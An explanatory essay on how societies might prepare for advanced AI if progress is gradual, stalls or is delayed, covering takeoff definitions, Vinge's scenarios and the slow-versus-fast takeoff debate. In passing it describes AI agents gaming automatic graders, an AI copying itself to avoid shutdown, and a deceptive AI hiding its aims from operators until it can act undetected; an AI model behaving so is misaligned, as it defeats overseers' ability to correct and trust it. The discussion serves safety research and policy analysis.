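# Preparing for advanced AI that arrives gradually, stalls or is delayed

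## What it means for AI progress to be gradual, stalled or delayed

Preparedness for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's ability to foresee, prevent, withstand and repair the harm that very capable AI systems could do. Much of the writing on the subject assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development and compresses years of advances into months or less. Progress could instead continue at a steady pace for decades. It could also stall because existing methods stop producing advances or money runs out, or developers and governments could choose to hold it back. Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would leave societies better prepared, partly because they use "slow" to mean different things.

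### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

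The argument gives a reason to think that one improvement could lead to another. But improvements might not come faster and faster, because each new design could be harder to find than the one before.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage at a NASA-sponsored symposium and gave the name "singularity" to what would follow. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the further future unpredictable to humans. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, apparently for ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence its essence. Vinge expected it within thirty years and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, though he explored futures in which it never comes in a later talk.

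Researchers call the loop in Good's argument recursive self-improvement. AI helps with AI research, which yields better systems that help more. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" describes only the structure of the loop, so the term also covers an AI system that helps people build an entirely different one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term even more broadly, including cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, which is the mechanism, from an intelligence explosion, which is the process it might drive, and a singularity, which is the supposed end state.

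By Ord's definition, the mechanism is already at work, because AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. That does not mean an explosion will follow. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even if AI systems became better at improving AI over several generations, sustained acceleration would not necessarily result.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop that could cause such an explosion. AI systems act as extra researchers, so better systems make the research workforce larger and faster, and that workforce then produces better systems. Several things slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both are limited. Some tasks may resist automation, and training a leading model can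 take three months or more. Chan and colleagues use a single number, r, the returns to research effort, to weigh the growth of the workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If r is above 1, fully automated research would speed up; at 1, it would hold its pace; below 1, it would slow down. They think an explosion is possible, based on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. AI researchers have not reached a consensus, and many reject the idea altogether, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

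### Transformative AI and takeoff

AI could change the world greatly without an intelligence explosion. To cover that possibility, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Another is whether AI-based surveillance or weapons could drive a transition of that size. A system might pass the second test while lacking many human abilities. The definition is demanding, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter it misunderstand it.

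Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes his scheme alongside a dozen others. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, a takeoff of months or years counts as slow. The researcher Paul Christiano instead defines a slow takeoff by how the growth of the world economy speeds up. Two people can therefore agree on every expected date and still disagree about whether the takeoff will be slow.

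CeSIA also separates takeoff from timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. A policy that delays advanced AI by ten years changes the timeline, but the takeoff could still be fast when it comes. Speed also doesn't determine how smooth a takeoff is, since even a slow one can include sudden jumps, and a fast one can follow a curve that forecasters predicted.

### Three speeds

The word "progress" covers three processes, and each can be fast or slow.

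The growth of capabilities is the easiest to measure. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. Measured by how long a human would need, the length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. The figures cover only one kind of task, and few employers would accept that success rate.

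Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developers into general use. Brookings, an American think tank, divides it into how many firms and workers adopt AI and how deeply AI changes the way they work. These can proceed at different speeds. ChatGPT spread very quickly, from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but user counts don't measure whether a hospital or a tax office has reorganised its work. Slow diffusion of dangerous capabilities gives defenders more time to prepare, because it lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability.

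The third process is institutional response, which includes writing laws, training inspectors and reorganising courts and schools around a new technology. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that the printing press made copying ideas much cheaper in the 1450s, but that societies took decades to adopt and govern it. Makrehchi proposes a rough test, under which AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, but something new is happening if AI overwhelms them within months.

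Vaccines illustrate how AI capabilities can advance much faster than their benefits spread. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and administer it to each recipient. Even if an AI system cut the design work from a year to an afternoon, which would be a large gain in capability, almost nobody would be immune a week later.

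*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, makes a similar argument about whole economies. Industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows slowly, expand. Growth then depends less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If AI automated most tasks but a few essential ones stayed slow, those few would limit overall growth. The paper argues that the same limit can apply to research and prevent explosive growth.

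So a government cannot predict the effects of AI from the speed of capability progress alone. In two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, with much of it built on models that anyone can download. Many people lose their jobs, and security measures are less effective.

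### Gradual progress, stalls and delays

Progress is gradual when AI capabilities keep improving without a runaway acceleration. It stalls when the most advanced AI goes through a period of little improvement for technical or financial reasons. It is delayed when developers or governments choose to postpone a capability or its release.

Gradual, stalled and delayed progress all remain possible. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), described futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and found the evidence up to October 2025 too weak to exclude any of them. Events have since ruled out a stall beginning at the end of 2025, though a later one is still conceivable. In March 2026, AI systems at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, were doing 1% of the company's research and development work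 with only broad human oversight. By August the share was 26%, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

A technical stall would mean that present methods had reached their limits. For more than a decade, models have improved predictably as developers added data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hobbs and colleagues stress that these "scaling laws" are patterns in past results and are not guaranteed to hold. In "Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developers run short of useful data, and AI agents learn to fool the automatic checkers that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment then stalls.

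A lack of funding can also be the first thing to slow progress. The cost of the computing power used to train a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024, and investors will keep paying only while they expect customers to value the result. The three speeds interact here because slow diffusion means weak returns, which can reduce funding for the research that improves capabilities. But diffusion can continue even if capabilities stop improving. In the OECD's stall scenario, companies keep building products from existing models and more people use them.

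Delay requires someone to deliberately slow AI development. Ord lists several ways to do this, including limits on monthly capability growth, compulsory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement. Vinge thought such restraint was hopeless because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. Another objection is that a halt creates an overhang of unused resources, especially computing power, which allows a sudden jump afterwards. CeSIA presents the reply that chipmakers would produce fewer chips if data centres stopped buying them. But this holds only for a long pause, since data centres could stockpile chips during a short one. Safety research could also advance during a pause.

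These causes matter for preparedness because they determine how progress resumes. A technical stall ends with a discovery, which nobody can schedule. If funding has run out, the knowledge remains and new money can restart the work. In a delay, someone may already know how to continue, and the delay lasts only as long as the agreement or self-restraint behind it.

### The parts of preparedness

A society can use such a period well for some parts of preparedness and poorly for others. Foresight means knowing what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. Companies hold much of this information because they use their strongest systems internally first, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on how far companies have automated their own research with AI. Prevention stops harm at its source, for example by making further development conditional on safety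 measures or confining risky tests to isolated networks.

Defence limits the damage when prevention fails, for example through better medical countermeasures against an engineered disease. Recovery means repairing the damage, and emergency plans for mass unemployment or for an AI system outside human control would support it. Both contribute to resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, which is useful even when nobody foresaw the specific harm.

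All four cost money, usually before anyone has been harmed, and when a defence works there is little to show for the expense. The remaining part is therefore the political will to pay for them. A country may have excellent forecasts but no budget to act on them, or it may spend heavily on guarding against the last disaster without anticipating the next one. Chan and colleagues conclude that current preparation is insufficient relative to the stakes.

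### Two intuitions about time

Most people first think that slower AI progress, whatever its cause, would allow more preparation of every kind. Laws, vaccine factories and trained inspectors take years to put in place, and an intelligence explosion would not allow that much time. Gradual progress would also let people learn from systems strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Developers today often discover that users can talk a model out of its safety rules, and they fix the weakness in the next version. CeSIA points out that in a fast takeoff they might have to find every such weakness beforehand. Ord argues that if each new model is far stronger than the last, society loses the chance to observe the harms caused by models of intermediate strength.

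The contrary intuition is that slow change can leave a society worse prepared. Without a shock, people stop heeding warnings and money goes to more urgent problems. Meanwhile the tools spread, and a capability that once required a leading laboratory becomes cheap enough for a criminal group. Organisations hand work over to AI one task at a time and lose the staff who could take it back. If this goes far enough, it becomes gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a takeover. None of this requires an intelligence explosion, and the Government Office for Science counts cyberattacks and human dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm even if capabilities improved only modestly from here.

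## Vernor Vinge's scenarios for a future without a singularity

Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea of the singularity, also considered what might happen if it never came. His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) described a future in which programmers cannot make use of ever more powerful computers, technical progress stalls, and humanity's chances of surviving the century may get worse. He gave it on 15 February 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. A singularity makes such long-term planning impractical almost by definition, because nobody can plan for a world beyond human understanding. Without one, Vinge said, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance.

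In his notes, Vinge warned readers that he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the evening, reports that he thought a singularity was the most likely outcome of all. But the wording in his notes leaves open that a catastrophe is more likely. Vinge (2010) repeated his judgment and kept to his original dates.

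### Scenarios and their symptoms

Vinge took the method behind the talk from an earlier one, given two years before to USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised listeners to work out several credible futures and list the symptoms that would appear if each were on its way, rather than rely on an extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or on a single grand projection. People who recognise the symptoms early can take advantage of opportunities, or perhaps prevent the future they point to. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

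Three of Vinge's four USENIX scenarios start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In "The Machines Stop", this exponential growth collapses, because so much depends on semiconductor parts, which a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable. In "Legacy Software Forever", it levels off. In the third, it continues long enough for the singularity to arrive. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", requires only a few more years of better hardware and some malignant improvements in software.

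"Legacy Software Forever" became the basis of the 2007 talk. Vinge summed up the scenario's mechanism in a half-joking rule, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software (E) grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware (H), or E = k log H, where k is a constant. If H doubles every two years, E rises by the same amount each time. Hardware a million times better than the starting point would bring only twice the gain of hardware a thousand times better. Vinge offered no data for this rule, but it shows how customers could lose interest in faster chips even while engineers could still make them.

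### The Age of Failed Dreams

In the 2007 version, nobody works out how to write the software for a thinking machine. Programming remains human engineering, and projects that try to exploit the growing power of computers fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and their owners abandon them. The Long Now Foundation's summary mentions billion-dollar projects at the FBI and the American tax authority that had already failed to run. Attempts at total automation have the worst results. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide.

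These failures reduce demand for better hardware, since no one can use it properly. Chip makers then slow their schedules, and Moore's law fails even though they may not have hit a physical barrier. Materials science research stagnates too, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular structures such as data storage are the last to stop improving. People have superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases, but lack the software to make good use of the data. By then, most are not surprised that human-level AI has failed to appear.

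Good's loop then runs in reverse, as poor software leads to weaker hardware, which holds back the research that might have improved both. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had described the same outcome with fewer steps, in which hardware levels off because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The later version adds an economic link, which is the step most open to doubt. Demand for chips could survive many failed projects if entertainment and storage kept growing, and Vinge expected those uses to hold up longest.

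Vinge saw some comfort in the early years of such an age. Under what he called Edelson's law, the number of important insights that people fail to make grows exponentially, because human minds cannot keep up with technology. A slowdown might let people catch up and even give them time to rewrite a century of bad software cleanly, though Vinge doubted that they would.

### Three paths over thousands of years

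Vinge plotted population against the power of the largest single energy sources. The curve starts with under a hundred thousand people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes through a billion people and one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches modern plants of 13 gigawatts. Even the Black Death is barely visible on this scale. He then extended the curve in three ways to show what could come next.

The scenario "A Return to MADness" is named after Mutually Assured Destruction (MAD), the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other because a war would destroy them both. Environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and on one "bad afternoon" the weapons go off. The survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, but he thought the logic of MAD planning constantly raised the level of damage planners would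 accept.

In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully to about three billion, and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. Education drives this path, as does how quickly people change their behaviour when they have hope, information and a way to communicate. Vinge saw early signs of it in the Internet and Wikipedia. Population and power then slowly rise again over thousands of years.

"The Wheel of Time" is a long series of disasters and recoveries. Vinge feared it was much more plausible than the Golden Age, because the Earth changes, human technology can do terrible damage, and even the best planning eventually fails. This argument depends heavily on the time span, because the Golden Age requires people to avoid every disaster large enough to bring down civilisation. If, for illustration, each century carried a 1% risk of such a disaster, the chance of at least one over 20,000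 years, the sort of period Vinge had in mind, would be about 87%.

Nobody knows how deep the falls would be or how long they would last, and the worst might leave no survivors. Vinge was fairly hopeful about the milder ones. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview with the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed, he argued that the ruins of cities would be richer sources of metal than most natural ores, and that survivors would have the advantage of knowing, as their ancestors had not, that an advanced civilisation was possible. He accepted that they would struggle to replace fossil fuels, since earlier generations had used up the easily accessible deposits.

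### Why survival could become more doubtful

Vinge thought the end of rapid progress might make humanity less likely to survive the century. Threats to the environment and resources would remain, as would the threat of war. In his first scenario, environmental stress pushes nations towards war. According to the Long Now Foundation, he thought a singularity might have cured that stress. He also thought that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget the years from 1970 to 1990, when states might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without any political decision to do so.

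Vinge also saw danger in a singularity. In a 2008 interview included in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he called the idea of a transition lasting about a hundred hours very scary. But he argued that avoiding the risks of superhuman AI would leave all the older risks in place, without the help such AI might have given.

People would also face those risks with very little experience. Vinge listed questions to which his only answer was "Who knows?", including how dangerous MAD really is and whether civilisation could fully recover from a major catastrophe. Medical researchers can answer comparable questions by following many people, as the Framingham study did when it tracked thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town to find the causes of heart disease, but humanity has only one history to study. Writing about the Cold War in *MADness*, Vinge (2013) called the twentieth century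 "our only test case" and attributed its survival more to luck than to wisdom. The historical record cannot show how much luck was involved, because survivors would see the same outcome whether the chance of avoiding nuclear war had been 90% or 30%.

### Longer lives and settlements in space

Vinge proposed research into extending life as one remedy. People who expect to be alive in five hundred years have a personal reason to care about that future, and some of them would eventually remember a distant past. He answered the objection that a large number of old people would deaden society by saying that nobody has yet met very old people with youthful bodies and minds. In Costello's *A singularity sensation*, an interview for a Stanford medical magazine, he predicted a social effect as great as that of any political revolution, with resentment among people under fifty, but thought that advice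 from people aged two or three hundred would make humanity more stable. He did not address the possibility that rulers might also stay in power for centuries.

His main remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. They would insure against a disaster on one planet and supply the missing experience. Over time, hundreds or thousands of separate human societies could compare their histories by radio, much as the Framingham researchers compared their patients.

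Vinge considered several objections:

- Some critics say that space would distract people from cleaning up the Earth. Vinge called this view beyond logical debate, and later added that anyone who stakes human survival on a kindly Earth ignores what science has found. That does not answer the worry about where limited money should go.
- Others say that no other place in the solar system could support a civilisation and that the stars are too far away. He replied that settlements in the asteroid belt might become richer than those on Earth, and that over thousands of years even slow ships could reach the stars.
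- Cheap access to space would come close to giving its users weapons of mass destruction, because an object at orbital speed carries enormous energy. Vinge granted this, and accepted what he hoped was a small risk in the short term for greater safety later.

Vinge thought the future of human spaceflight depended on launch costs. Reaching low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram in 2007, about the same as in 1980, and he urged people to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut this at least tenfold. He said governments could help by offering prizes or guaranteeing to buy launches at a set price, but he feared that a military arms race was more likely to bring the cost down.

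### The symptoms in 2026

By Vinge's own method, the Age of Failed Dreams had not begun by late 2026. Its first symptom was that human engineers would still write software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google's chief executive said AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a similar statement from OpenAI's president, who included code that people and models wrote together.

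The share is lower and harder to establish elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Vinge worried more about whether software works than about who writes it. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model did the grading. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Claude still failed on about a quarter of the most open-ended tasks, so these results are no reason to dismiss the example of the dozen aircraft.

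Demand for hardware has risen, whereas in the scenario it falls. In November 2026 the chip designer Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) attributes the rise to demand for AI infrastructure and gives the company's forecast for the following quarter as about $130 billion. This fits Vinge's claim in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) that demand should continue as long as programmers could successfully exploit better chips. But sales also reflect what buyers hope to gain, and earlier AI booms ended in "AI winters" when such hopes were disappointed.

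The evidence on the last link in the chain, stagnating research, concerns AI rather than materials science. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the average result was about three times faster than the original, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The evidence from 2026 looks more like the singularity scenario in Vinge's USENIX talk. He expected the largest projects to outgrow conventional software engineering, neural networks to succeed, and programming to resemble training or teaching. He also asked whether anyone should trust such software with human lives. These signs do not prove that a singularity will follow, and Anthropic itself says its models still fall well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue.

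### The threats that do not depend on software

A stall could still come later, for reasons other than the one Vinge gave. Anthropic names three possible causes: good research judgment might not emerge from more data and computing power, chip production might fall short, or energy supply might be inadequate. It thinks a stall is unlikely, but says that of the futures it considers, this one would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. This is compatible with Vinge's fear, because Anthropic means time to adapt to AI, while Vinge was thinking of nuclear arsenals and environmental damage, which would remain dangerous even if AI stopped improving. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling had made a similar point in the same lecture series. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), he called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" and observed that computer networks had accelerated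 wildly while the world was running short of water.

This part of Vinge's argument holds even if its premise is false, because war between great powers is dangerous whether or not programmers succeed, and humanity still has only one history to learn from. In *MADness*, Vinge made the case without mentioning failed software. He ranked such a war as the greatest threat, measured by likelihood times destructiveness, for as long as people live within range of their own weapons. He urged the public to resist claims that MAD is a safe strategy. He also urged researchers to study how unintended wars begin, especially the First World War, when alliances drew large powers into a small country's quarrel.

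The software progress that disproved the Age of Failed Dreams could make this danger worse. MAD relies on complex automation that acts faster than any human can respond, so better software could leave less time to stop an unintended war.

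## Whether a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one

AI has not stalled in the way Vinge described, so a takeoff may still happen. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes generally think a slow one would be safer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, gave slow takeoff its best-known definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it was more likely than a fast one.

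### What counts as slow

Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It should also double over eight years before it doubles over two. In a fast takeoff, growth might jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

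If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which gives these figures:

| Time to double | Growth per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly the recent rate |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Fastest doubling on record |
| 8 years | 9% | |
| 4 years | 19% | Must come first in a slow takeoff |
| 2 years | 41% | |
| 1 year | 100% | |

The fastest doubling of world output on record took 15 years and ended in 1977, according to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which uses estimates covering about 7,000 years. Even a "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, would therefore mean far faster growth than any in history. If the one-year doubling came straight after the four-year one, output would quadruple in five years, compared with 47 years at 3% annual growth. Davidson expects people to be struggling to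 keep up with events once growth reaches 20% a year, which is close to the rate of a four-year doubling.

In a slow takeoff, growth would speed up about as abruptly as it has in the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. A fast takeoff would be the first such case in about 5,000 years.

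A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still feel very fast to those living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

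A slow takeoff doesn't necessarily postpone the danger. Christiano pointed out that it means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before more capable ones arrive. Davidson adds that, for a given amount of computing power needed to train fully capable AI, a slower takeoff means that AI arrives earlier, because the weaker systems speed up the research. People would have more time between the first serious signs and the most dangerous systems, but possibly less time in total.

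### Whether weaker systems would matter

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He argues that somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI first, and that it would affect the economy and military power almost as much. The world would then be changing rapidly, and people would be alarmed, before the most powerful systems arrived.

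Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, disputed the second step in a line-by-line reply published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that their effects must be proportionate. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of the impact on their environment. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to sustain one, but it produced no useful power.

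Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being good at science or industry, so their uselessness at both shows little about what happens when engineers deliberately try to make each version of an AI system more useful than the last. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a large gain in general ability, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

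Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He doubted that weaker AI could overcome obstacles such as the slow approval of new vaccines.

This dispute affects safety as well as forecasting, because nearly every advantage of a slow takeoff depends on weaker systems being powerful enough for people to learn from them. In *The first type of transformative AI?*, the research organisation Forethought considers a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI would get little outside attention before it transformed the world. Forethought finds the arguments for focusing on that scenario weak, partly because today's systems already seem close to the kind that could cause important changes.

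### The case for more time

One advantage of a slow takeoff is that researchers could work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist. Davidson expects this to be the most valuable safety work, because systems built and trained in similar ways should fail in similar ways. For example, researchers studying whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching can learn more from a real model with a mild form of that fault than from reasoning about an imaginary one.

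In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time they build an AI that could permanently take control if they got it wrong. He rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Surgeons also have to succeed the first time they operate on a particular patient, but they have trained on others.

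A slow takeoff would also get more people working on alignment. If weaker systems are widely used, many alignment problems will first appear as faults in ordinary products, and companies will pay their own engineers to fix them. In a sudden takeoff, alignment might never look much more urgent than it did beforehand, so most of the research would be done by the few people who were already worried.

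Institutions would gain time too. If one small project could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in a week, everyone's safety would depend on that project's precautions. If that took several years, outsiders could notice where the project was heading and impose controls. Davidson also thinks a slower takeoff makes it less likely that one group gains enough of a lead to dominate the world, because others have time to catch up.

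### Warning shots

Much of the hope that a slow takeoff will be safer rests on warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events that fall short of catastrophe and lead people to act in time. A fast takeoff leaves less time for such events to occur and for people to respond. But even a terrible event may not lead to a useful response.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that favours halting the development of more capable AI, lists what an event would need to cause such a halt. It must come early enough, and suddenly enough that people don't gradually get used to the danger. It must be shocking, and it must surprise people who had dismissed the risk. The public must blame AI and turn against further development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

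The essay finds serious weaknesses in every candidate it examines:

- A pandemic caused with the help of AI would be sudden and horrifying, but investigators might never establish the role of AI. They still have not settled the origin of COVID-19. Governments might also want more advanced AI to help them develop treatments.
- A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to connect to AI. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to ransom, and the resulting shortages led to panic buying. Far fewer people remember the 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. But the likely response to an AI-assisted attack would be to buy AI for defence.
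- Armed robots confronting people would make frightening images, yet each step so far has passed without a global outcry. Ukraine captured a Russian position in April 2026 using unmanned machines alone.

These are failures only for someone who wants AI development to stop. A government that responded to a cyberattack by repairing its water and power systems would still be better prepared for the next one. But those repairs might help very little if the main danger is an AI that people cannot control.

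*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the starkest version of this objection. An AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a much weaker one, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the real problem was AI in the wrong hands and ask to build better defensive AI as quickly as possible. This argument is strongest if dangerous behaviour appears only in AI that is already clever enough to hide it. If weaker systems try similar things and fail, their attempts would be relevant evidence.

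Even relevant evidence may not change people's minds much. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their disagreement would have narrowed most if an evaluator had found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would then have raised their probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is probably too small an increase to persuade most of them to support a halt.

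COVID-19 tested how governments respond to a warning. It caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, but countries have done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) took the pandemic as a reason to doubt that governments would respond adequately to AI. Christiano largely shares this worry. In 2019 he thought it about as likely as not that humanity would rise to a new, very high-stakes challenge, and the pandemic lowered his confidence.

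COVID-19 is better evidence of how governments respond to disasters than of how engineers respond to failures. Many of the missing measures will bring few benefits until the next pandemic, whereas AI companies lose customers when their products misbehave, so they have a reason to fix at least the faults that customers can see.

### How a slow takeoff could make things worse

People could become overconfident if early systems seem harmless. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that understands just enough to avoid actions its operators would object to, leading them to conclude that it is a good AI. Such an AI would wait if it expected to hide only 95% of what it was doing, but might act against their wishes once it was sure of hiding everything. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would behave at that point.

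Near misses can have the same effect. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* notes that investigators of industrial accidents usually find many earlier signs of trouble. People had reasons to ignore those signs, and nothing terrible happened immediately afterward, so they came to see the faults as normal.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before any AI is good enough at it to be dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they may never notice the other problems, but if they succeed, they can study those too. He also thinks an AI would find it hard to hide its abilities throughout training, because developers keep rewarding impressive results, so training would weed out systems that held back. This argument applies more to hidden abilities than to hidden intentions, since an AI could do impressive work while disguising what it wanted. Christiano concedes that companies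 can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

A second danger is that society comes to depend on AI before it recognises the risk. If hospitals, armies and tax offices can no longer work without it, a government that becomes alarmed will find it very hard to turn back. Gradual change also lacks an obvious moment to stop and check. Before testing a nuclear bomb, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN physicists reviewed the safety of their particle collider before switching it on. When AI improves gradually, it is less clear which model release needs such a review. Christiano's own 2019 account of how AI could go wrong includes a gradual loss of human influence.

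But dependence can also make people more careful. Societies rely heavily on power grids and nuclear plants, and they impose strict safety rules on both because failures can do so much harm. Governments could also create the decision point that gradual progress lacks by requiring a review whenever a model reaches a set level of capability, similar to the compulsory pauses Ord proposed. They would have to choose those levels before the benefits of going further became too tempting.

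More time also allows more people to acquire the technology. Davidson points out that a slow takeoff makes domination by one group less likely, but a larger number of capable developers makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless or malicious. Safety measures must then work everywhere, including in the least careful company or country.

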